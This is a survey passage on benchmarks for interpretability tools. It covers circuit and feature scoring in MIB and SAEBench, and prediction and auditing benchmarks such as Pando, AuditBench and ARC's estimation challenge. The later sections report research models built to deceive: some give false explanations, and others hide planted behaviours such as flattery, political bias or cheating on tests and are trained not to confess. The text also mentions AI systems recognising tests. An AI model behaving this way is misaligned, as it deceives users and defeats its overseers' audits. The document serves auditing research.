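*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a broad comparison of this kind. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. Four of its five models are the existing language models GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small network that the researchers trained, as in InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification.

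Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations. Developers can tune their tools on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private sentences contain names and objects that never appear in the public ones.

| | Circuit track | Causal-variable track |
|---|---|---|
| What a tool submits | An importance score for every part, or a set of circuits of different sizes | A location, a function that rewrites the activations there as features, its inverse, and a list of the features that carry the variable |
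| What the benchmark does | Replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt | Swaps the listed features between two prompts |
| What counts as success | The output hardly changes | The output changes as the hypothesised algorithm predicts |

The second format is much less tied to transformers than the first. It requires a list of numbers that can be read and overwritten, which every architecture has, and it accepts neurons, directions, SAE features and non-linear features. The first format requires a diagram of attention heads and MLP blocks. A designer could draw a similar diagram for a state-space model, but its parts would not correspond to those of a transformer, so circuit sizes could not be compared between the two.

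### Scoring a circuit

The circuit scores start from faithfulness, the share of the network's behaviour that a circuit C recovers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer for the original prompt over the right answer for the counterfactual one. N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. Suppose m is 3 for N and −3 for ∅. A circuit with an m of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit that leaves out a head that lowers m might have an m of 6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.5.

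Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, where k is the largest share of the network's connections that the circuit may contain. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding the parts that help the network answer correctly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the network's behaviour, and zero is the best score. The benchmark approximates both integrals by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of connections to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

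This calculation gives small circuits very little weight. A tool whose circuits fail completely at up to 5 per cent of connections and work perfectly from 10 per cent gets a CMD of about 0.07. A tool whose circuits recover nothing until they include every connection gets 0.75, which is also what random circuits scored on GPT-2. People can hope to understand only small circuits, so a designer should also publish faithfulness at each size.

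The table gives some of the results. For the network with the known circuit, the score is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect objects, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
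| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), counterfactual replacement | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, replacement with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Similar method for whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

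Averaged gradients did best overall. Replacing connections one at a time gave uneven results, which is surprising because this method measures each connection's effect exactly. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change at once.

The last column complicates the ranking. Information flow routes, which compare the vectors that parts write and read without any intervention, did badly on CMD but found the known circuit as well as averaged gradients did. EAP with counterfactual replacement clearly beat EAP with averages on the language models, but not on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the advantage on the language models, because the benchmark also scores circuits with counterfactual replacements. Part of that advantage may therefore come from using the same intervention as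 the test. A single specially trained network is too little evidence to settle this, but it shows why a designer should include some cases with known answers.

### What a part costs

To compare circuits made of different parts, the benchmark converts everything into connections:

size = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u), summed over the circuit's connections from u to v

Suppose an attention head has 200 outgoing connections and only three matter for the task. A tool that selects individual connections can include just those three. A tool that selects whole heads is counted as including all 200, even if it has identified the right head. If a tool selects 1 per cent of the head's neurons, it is counted as including two connections. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that circuits made of whole components can't be as sparse as circuits made of connections. The poor scores of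 methods that select whole components therefore partly reflect how the connections are counted, and the fairest comparison is between tools that select the same kind of part.

Even a known circuit's size depends on how the circuit is defined. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted circuits from InterpBench, which keeps or replaces whole components, into lists of connections. For one network, the published diagram had 30 connections, but reproducing what the original circuit did required 587. A tool that returned only those 30 could have failed a test based on interventions.

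### Scoring a causal variable

In the other track, a method has to isolate one variable from its neighbours. For example, a multiple-choice question might say that a box is brown and offer brown as option D. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the answer's position, the fourth, and then looks up the letter there. Suppose a counterfactual prompt has its answer in second position and labels its options Q, R, S and T. Copying only the position from the counterfactual prompt's run into the original's should make the network answer B, the second letter in the original prompt. Copying the letter instead should make it answer R.

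The main baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation. For neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and SAE features, a separate procedure learns which ones to swap. The last two rows of the table come from a public contest that used the same benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). All figures are interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

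| Features | Answer's position | Answer's letter | Carry in addition | A city's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| All activations at once | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
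| Orthogonal contest entry | – | – | 53 (65) | 70 (79) |
| Non-linear contest entry | 81 (94) | 95 (100) | – | 70 (78) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than plain neurons for this purpose. Their evidence is good for the known variables they tested. The comparison with DAS is less fair, because DAS is trained to maximise the same accuracy that the benchmark measures, whereas SAEs are trained without information about the task. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a ceiling for unsupervised tools.

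Swapping all the activations isolates nothing, yet in the best layer it gave perfect results for the answer's letter, because copying everything late in the network also copies the answer. The answer's position is a better test, since copying everything then produces the wrong response, such as R when the right one is B.

Every method gets weak results on the carry variable. The network may have no such variable, or it may store one in a form these tools can't read. Mueller and colleagues say that beating the baselines will take genuine progress. But Sutter and colleagues trained maps that scored well on this same variable by joining two unrelated directions, so a higher score would not be enough to show progress.

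### What the contest's non-linear methods gained

Four teams entered the contest with ten methods, but only one team, with two methods, entered the causal-variable track. Its non-linear method passes the features through a small neural network while learning them. Its orthogonal method uses only tanh, a simple squashing function. On Llama-3.1, both methods improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points for a city's country, continent and language. The gains on multiple choice were smaller, and the orthogonal method did not improve on DAS for the carry.

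These results show that swapping the new features changes the network's answers as predicted more often, on test data the team could not see. They don't show that the network stores the variables non-linearly. Arad and colleagues describe the small neural network as part of training only, so it may just help training find a better linear subspace. The orthogonal method also did about as well without the small network.

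The results also don't show that the variables were already in the network. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls. The same problem makes an unrestricted alignment map uninformative. Averaging over layers makes it worse, because a variable may be readable in only a few layers, and a tool can raise its average by producing the right answer in layers where the network doesn't hold the variable in usable form. The gains for cities are somewhat more reassuring because they also appear in the best layer.

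Training effort is another possible explanation. The contest compared the entries with DAS scores taken from the original benchmark. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a method that matched or beat those scores in all but two cases, but its advantage disappeared when DAS had the same data and training budget. The multiple-choice test set also has only 50 private questions, so a gain of a few points there means little.

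In the circuit track, which method won depended on the metric. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, averaging the ratings of four methods raised CPR to 2.43 from 1.85, the best result for a gradient method, but left CMD at 0.03. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Its circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

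### Cases in which nothing should change

A tool that found nothing would score 50 per cent on a balanced equality task, because half of the swaps should leave the output unchanged. It would score much higher if most of the swaps were of this kind. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore tests sensitivity on pairs in which the variable changes and invariance on pairs in which it stays the same.

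Suppose 90 per cent of the pairs require no change. Tool A changes nothing, while tool B correctly handles 80 per cent of the pairs that require a change and 85 per cent of the rest.

| | Sensitivity | Invariance | Score on the mixed set | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Tool B | 80% | 85% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

The mixed score ranks the useless tool first. Averaging sensitivity and invariance corrects the ranking, but a designer should also publish both scores, since a tool that copies all the activations can do well on sensitivity alone.

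How to interpret a low score also depends on the proportion of cases that require no change. In MIB's addition task, half of the pairs always require a change and the other half require one about half the time, so a tool that did nothing would be right on about 25 per cent of pairs. On Gemma-2, every kind of feature averaged between 29 and 33 per cent, only slightly better than doing nothing.

In RAVEL, the test that supplied the questions about cities, half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the tool is changing and half ask about another attribute. If the tool changes Paris's country to Japan, the answer about its country should change but the answer about its language should not.

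### Removing the rest of the network

Replacing the signals from outside a circuit can also distort its score, because the components inside depend on those signals. Suppose a component fires when its inputs add up to more than 10. In the intact network, it receives 6 from inside the circuit and 5 from outside, so it fires. If the test replaces the outside signal with 3, the total is 9 and the component doesn't fire, even though the test didn't change the component itself. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

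The study tested whether the standard score leads to bad choices between circuits. This score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the intact network's. The study covered four tasks with previously published circuits for pretrained language models, and ten InterpBench networks. It also measured the share of new prompts on which each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network (for one task, a correct answer). Two circuits of equal size counted as misranked if the one with the higher standard score had the lower share.

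The researchers first edited known circuits at random, without using a discovery tool. Ordinary resampling, which replaces signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits in the language models. They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. The results for the language models were worse.

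| Discovery method | Misranked under resampling | Average loss | Misranked when signals become zero | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is how much lower the chosen circuit scored on the yardstick. Under resampling it was usually small. The yardstick used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point difference is three runs out of 300, and some of the misrankings may be due to chance. The two measures can also disagree without any distortion, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer that was nearly tied. But some losses were large, especially when the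 test replaced signals with zeros. Two other standard scores had similar error rates.

To test whether the altered context was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts, with an average loss of 3.4 points. They restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. For 96 pairs, a combination that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on the other. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

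This is strong evidence that context contributes to the errors, because the circuits never changed. The evidence would be stronger with a measure of how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Restoration also can't replace the standard score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute by itself.

The measure used to check the standard score has the same weakness as the score, because it also runs the circuit in an altered context. It measures the circuit's answers while resampled activations replace everything outside the circuit. Moreover, a circuit can give the right answers without being the network's mechanism. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that the standard score fails to predict behaviour under resampling, and they leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

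### Why one intervention is not enough

Replacing signals with zeros caused the most errors overall, but no replacement was safest for every task. In the random-edit experiment, comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and its edited versions went wrong in 33.9 per cent of cases when signals were replaced with averages, but only 3.9 per cent when they were replaced with zeros.

Where the intervention takes place also matters, because a test at one point in a circuit can miss a difference between models that shows up at another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares an ordinary GPT-2 with one trained to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the heads that write the final name, both models behaved as the hypothesised algorithm predicted 99.5 per cent of the time. When they swapped an earlier variable, in the heads that suppress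 the repeated name, the prediction held 93 per cent of the time for the trained model and 64.5 per cent for the ordinary one.

The choice of effect measure can matter more at some intervention strengths than at others. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), three ways of measuring the change in output gave overlapping results when each swap had a probability of 20 per cent or less, but clearly different results at 50 per cent. Méloux and colleagues also found that changing the amount of noise added to the input changed which components their tool identified. A designer should treat different strengths and measures as different questions about the network and report a score for each.

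An average score can also hide which inputs an explanation fails on. An accuracy of 80 per cent might mean occasional errors on every type of sentence or complete failure on one type. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swapping the variable between them works in both directions, then looks for clusters of linked inputs. This separates the inputs that the explanation covers from those it doesn't.

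### Scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench compares only SAEs, so it can use more specialised tests. Karvonen and colleagues included eight:

| Quality | Tests |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts | Sparse probing; feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one |
| Being understandable | Whether a language model can describe a feature and predict when it fires |
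| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations |
| Separating concepts | RAVEL; unlearning of a chosen subject; spurious correlation removal (SCR); targeted probe perturbation (TPP) |

Sparse probing trains a probe on only a few SAE features, so the probe succeeds only if those features capture the concept. SCR starts with a biased probe. For example, the probe might learn to recognise professors from data in which every professor is a man, and so rely partly on gender. The test switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much better the probe identifies the profession. TPP trains a probe for each of several professions, switches off the features that matter most to one probe, and checks whether only that probe gets worse.

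Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the results into one number, because the tests have different scales and users have different priorities. The best settings also differ between tests. TPP scores were best with more than 400 features active at once, far above the usual 20 to 200, whereas features were often easier to understand when fewer were active. The Matryoshka design scored better on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

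Chanin audited six of the suite's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, and concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Those were the only two measures whose scores could fall as training continued. He also ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

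| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall separation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP at this setting, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

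A precise test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and built a perfect SAE from those features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35. SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones when the test switched off 10 features, but −0.64 when it switched off 500. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was about zero. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn.

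Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable measure overall. It uses 113 data sets, compared with five in the original sparse probing test, which suggests that adding data sets might improve the other tests. It was still poor at separating SAEs of similar design. Sparse probing also separated SAEs poorly on the artificial data, where almost every SAE scored above 99 per cent accuracy on single features, although their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

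This check covers only linear features. Chanin could not apply it to RAVEL or automatic descriptions, because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language. The evidence against SCR and TPP is stronger, because they also failed on SAEs trained on a real language model.

### Comparing features from different kinds of tool

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) puts SAEs, probes, the logit lens and a trained variant called the tuned lens into one format. An encoder turns activations into features that people can name, and a decoder turns the features back into activations. The benchmark can then change a feature, decode the result and test whether the network's text changes as intended. It also measures how coherent the text remains, since a large enough change can produce the intended word in otherwise incoherent text.

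The lenses did best at simple, concrete changes, which fits tools that translate activations into words. All the methods were inconsistent across features and models, and changing the internals often produced less coherent text than asking for the change in a prompt. A designer should therefore include a prompting baseline if the score is meant to show practical value. The format works for many kinds of tools, but it can't score a tool that detects a concept without being able to change it.

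Written descriptions of neurons need a different test. *CoSy* (2024) feeds the description to an image generator, shows the generated pictures to the network and compares the neuron's activations with those for ordinary photographs of random subjects. As *LINE* (2026) explains, one of the benchmark's two scores treats the neuron as a classifier that separates the two sets. The score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does, so 0.5 means the description is no better than a random one.

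This method works for any description in ordinary language, including concepts that nobody has collected photographs of. But it checks only whether pictures generated from the description activate the neuron, not whether other things do. If a neuron responds to both dogs and wheels, the description "dogs" could still get a high score. The result also depends on the image generator, which may draw some concepts badly or give all its pictures a style that the neuron detects. Comparing them with pictures that the same generator draws from unrelated descriptions would help rule out the effect of style.

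### A scoring procedure

The following steps combine the researchers' recommendations with inferences from their results.

1. **Publish the format and the prices.** State which parts a tool may submit and how the benchmark measures their size. Rank tools that submit connections, whole components and features separately before attempting an overall comparison.

2. **Test each score on known answers.** Submit the correct answer, several damaged versions of it, a random answer, one that changes nothing and one that changes everything. The correct answer should come first, and the score should fall as the damage increases. Drop or repair any score that fails, before any real tool is ranked. Use more than one source of known answers, since a score may work only on compiled networks or artificial activations.

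3. **Separate sensitivity from invariance.** For each variable, make one test set in which it changes and another in which it doesn't. Include pairs in which a neighbouring variable changes, to catch tools that copy too much. Publish both results and what a tool that does nothing would get.

4. **Use several interventions.** For circuits, replace outside signals with activations from other prompts, with averages and with zeros, and report each result. At least one intervention should differ from those that tools use in training. If two circuits swap places when the intervention changes, treat their order as unresolved. Restoring a few of the intact signals can help to find out why.

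5. **Equalise the effort.** As with the complexity budget, give learned methods equal resources, and report how long each takes. Chang and colleagues cut the time for DAS on a multiple-choice task from 510 minutes to 25 by first narrowing down the layers to search, while accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 87.5 per cent. A ranking by accuracy alone would hide that saving.

6. **Measure the noise.** Repeat the scoring with new random seeds and new samples of prompts, and call two tools tied if they differ by less than the repeats do.

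7. **Keep the results apart.** Besides separate scores for each architecture, publish them for each task, layer and circuit size, along with the kinds of input on which a tool fails. Show whether other reasonable weights would change any overall ranking.

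## Scoring predictions and discoveries

A benchmark can score what a tool helps its user predict or discover, without requiring the tool to identify parts of the network. For example, the user might have to predict which cars a model will recommend buying, or discover whether it secretly favours one country. The tool can then return a neuron, a heat map or a sentence, as long as the user gets the right answer. But people can often answer such questions without looking inside the network, so the designer has to measure how much the tool contributed.

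### Describing a function

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could describe more than 2,000 functions that the researchers had built. Some functions calculate with numbers and others edit strings of letters. A third group imitates components of a language model, for example by returning a high value for words related to plants. Some of the functions have a deliberate exception. One, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

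The language model could run a function on any input but could not see its code. It then had to describe the function in words, write a program that did the same thing, or both. A numeric program passed if its average squared error was less than a tenth of the true function's average squared value. A string program had to give exactly the right output on test inputs. To score a description in words, another language model read it and chose which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

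The best model, GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately, often because it missed an exception. That figure is dated, since much stronger models have appeared, but the effect of the scoring rule still matters. On the same string functions, GPT-4 scored 23 per cent when judged on its programs and 82 per cent when judged on its descriptions. A vague description can be enough to pick one example out of three.

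The choice of inputs also made a large difference. On functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 scored 56 per cent when it chose all the inputs itself and 89 per cent when it started with ten supplied words, two of them related to the concept. Without those words, it tended to begin with ones like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. A tool could therefore raise the score just by suggesting better inputs.

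FIND measures how well an assistant runs experiments and writes a description from them. This skill also affects the results of tools that look inside a network. FIND doesn't test whether a tool can interpret a network's internals, because Schwettmann and colleagues treated every function as a black box, including the numeric functions that small neural networks carry out.

### Predicting a model's decisions

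*Pando* compares tools that read a network's internals with a baseline that doesn't. Its 720 models are versions of Gemma-2-2B that answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car. Each model receives ten details and decides by a hidden rule that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, and another third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on other details. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

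An investigator receives a model's answers to ten random inputs, usually with one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The score is the share it predicts correctly.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
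| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over decision trees (no language model) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

In the group of models that gave truthful explanations of themselves, asking the models worked better than any tool. In the other two groups, only the gradient-based tools clearly helped. The better one, relevance patching, estimates how much each detail contributed to an answer.

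The last row shows how much can be learned from the ten answers without looking inside the network. It gives the score of an ordinary program that searches for decision trees consistent with the answers and takes a vote among them. On the models with false explanations, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree, but its success suggests that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten answers.

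This matters for interpreting a limit that *Pando* proves on how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the investigator knows from that input, the ten answers and any explanation. If I is 0.02 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, there can be no gain.

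The limit applies to an investigator who uses every clue perfectly. A real investigator might do better with a tool that adds no information but presents the clues more clearly. A measured gain therefore shows that the tool helped that investigator, but not that it found something that could never have been learned from the answers.

Designers should also publish a separate score for what a tool found, because prediction accuracy does not always show this. The benchmark scores whether the proposed rule includes the right details, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and unnecessary ones. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. Predictions also require the right thresholds, such as the price above which the model refuses to buy, and the tool helped less with those.

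The gain also depends on how many answers the investigator sees. With only three, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the baseline on models that gave false explanations or none, and the lead shrank as the investigator saw more.

A further analysis helps explain why the other tools did badly. Whether a detail belonged to the hidden rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond the effects of which detail it was and what value it had. The figure for the logit lens was 2 per cent. Its scores depended mostly on which detail it was, so they showed that the model was reading about a car's colour, for instance, but not whether the colour affected the decision. This result is partly due to the training recipe, since the logit lens did better on some of these models after other researchers retrained them.

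### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high scores by improper means. Three of the four teams discovered its objective, but four teams are too few to compare many tools, and nobody can replay a game after learning the answer.

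AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start afresh each time. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four versions come from planting the behaviour through either chats or documents, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

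Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The investigator can always chat with the model it is investigating and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge finds the behaviour in any of them.

| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
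| Continuing raw text, with a helper that writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Instead, they use another language model to write a varied set of prompts and return all the answers. Tool outputs don't count toward the investigator's limit of 25,000 tokens, so the investigator can see many more answers within that limit. Part of the gain may come from this additional testing. A stricter comparison would let the investigator without a tool send the model as many prompts.

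The five tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Even the favourable result should be treated with some caution, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs without a tool and in eight with SAE features. It succeeded in 15 runs when a helper forced the first words of the model's answers, so finding the behaviour didn't require access to the model's internals.

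A tool can also score low because the investigator fails to use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool supplies useful evidence but the agent doesn't benefit. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the text-continuation tool without a helper, it never used the tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A designer can tell whether the tool or the investigator failed by also checking whether the tool's raw output contains the evidence needed to find the answer.

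### Estimating a number from the weights

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest held in 2026, needs neither an investigator nor a judge because the answer is a list of numbers. The Alignment Research Center, which does research on AI safety, organised it with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants receive a network's weights and have to estimate the average value of each neuron in its final layer over random inputs. The network computes

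h₀ = x and hₗ = ReLU(Wₗhₗ₋₁)

where x is a list of independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and Wₗ holds the weights of layer l.

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. A mechanistic estimate instead uses the weights to calculate how averages and other statistics change from layer to layer. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* connects this to a long-term aim of finding out whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Tests on sample inputs might never include those situations, and a highly intelligent system might recognise the tests.

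The organisers calculate reference answers by running each network on a very large number of inputs. They then score an entry as

score = mean squared error × max(r, C/B)

where C is the computation used, B is the budget and lower scores are better. The minimum multiplier, r, limits the reward for cheap but inaccurate answers. The challenge's main page sets r at 0.5, while AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives 0.1.

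The networks are untrained. The organisers draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. This variance keeps the size of the activations stable across layers. If the n values entering a layer have an average square of v, each weighted sum has a variance of n × (2/n) × v = 2v. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which halves the average square, returning it to v.

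AIcrowd notes that this predictability helps analytical methods. However, an estimator that relies on it may presuppose regularities of random weights that training would destroy. The Alignment Research Center chose random networks because estimation is already hard for even tiny trained ones. It hopes to solve the random case and then work out how to adapt the methods at each step of training. Until it does, a good score is evidence only about random networks.

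The networks' shape also affected which methods did well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on wide networks, but such methods break down as networks get deeper. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make mechanistic methods more competitive. This is reasonable in a contest meant to improve those methods, but a neutral comparison would need networks of several shapes.

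Participants' write-ups show how much scores differed between approaches in Phase 1. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs, chosen without reference to any particular network. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling, which scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey, covers a team whose sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The same team's mechanistic entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse and also worse than plain sampling.

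Mechanistic analysis still contributed to that team's better entry. The team calculated statistics through the first nine layers and used them to correct the final sampled averages. This correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7.8 to 26.3). The comparison is better evidence of the value of analysing the weights than the leaderboard is, because it uses the same estimator with and without the correction.

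A compute budget works only if the organisers can measure computation reliably. The Alignment Research Center warned from the start that entrants could hack its compute counter. According to jamesrahenry, the organisers removed two entries with extraordinarily low scores at the end of Phase 1 and did not publicly explain the technical reasons. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation that the counter did not measure.

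The organisers also recognise that a good score doesn't prove understanding. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, with less interest in methods that rely on heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) adds that judges want mechanistic analysis that measurably improved the score. The prize combines a numerical test with human judgement, which makes it less objective.

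### Predicting whether a correct answer is robust

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* applies the idea to trained language models and olympiad mathematics. For each problem, the organisers write a template and a short program that calculates the correct answer to any variant. One template, for example, lets them change the side lengths of a triangle. An entry receives a type of change and a problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the resulting variants.

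Entries may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any black-box statistics, and may run for up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs. The score is the share of correct predictions. The private test combines 30 problems with at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. These cases are not fully independent, because an unusually fragile problem may affect every model.

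The proposal gives early results for two baselines on one model, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A probe on the model's activations scored 58 per cent (± 7.5), which is weak evidence that the probe detected anything useful. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning scored 69 per cent (± 10.1).

The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually be insufficient, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. Two more baselines would help test it. One would use only the text of the problem, in case some problems are fragile for every model. The other would generate its own variants of the problem and check whether the model's answers stayed consistent. If either baseline did as well as the tools, the contest would not be measuring insight into the model's reasoning.

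### When simple methods do just as well

One objection to all these formats is that a good score may come from ordinary testing or a capable assistant and show nothing about the network's representations. The results above give this objection considerable support. Asking the model was the best method in one part of Pando, and better prompts helped more than access to the internals in AuditBench.

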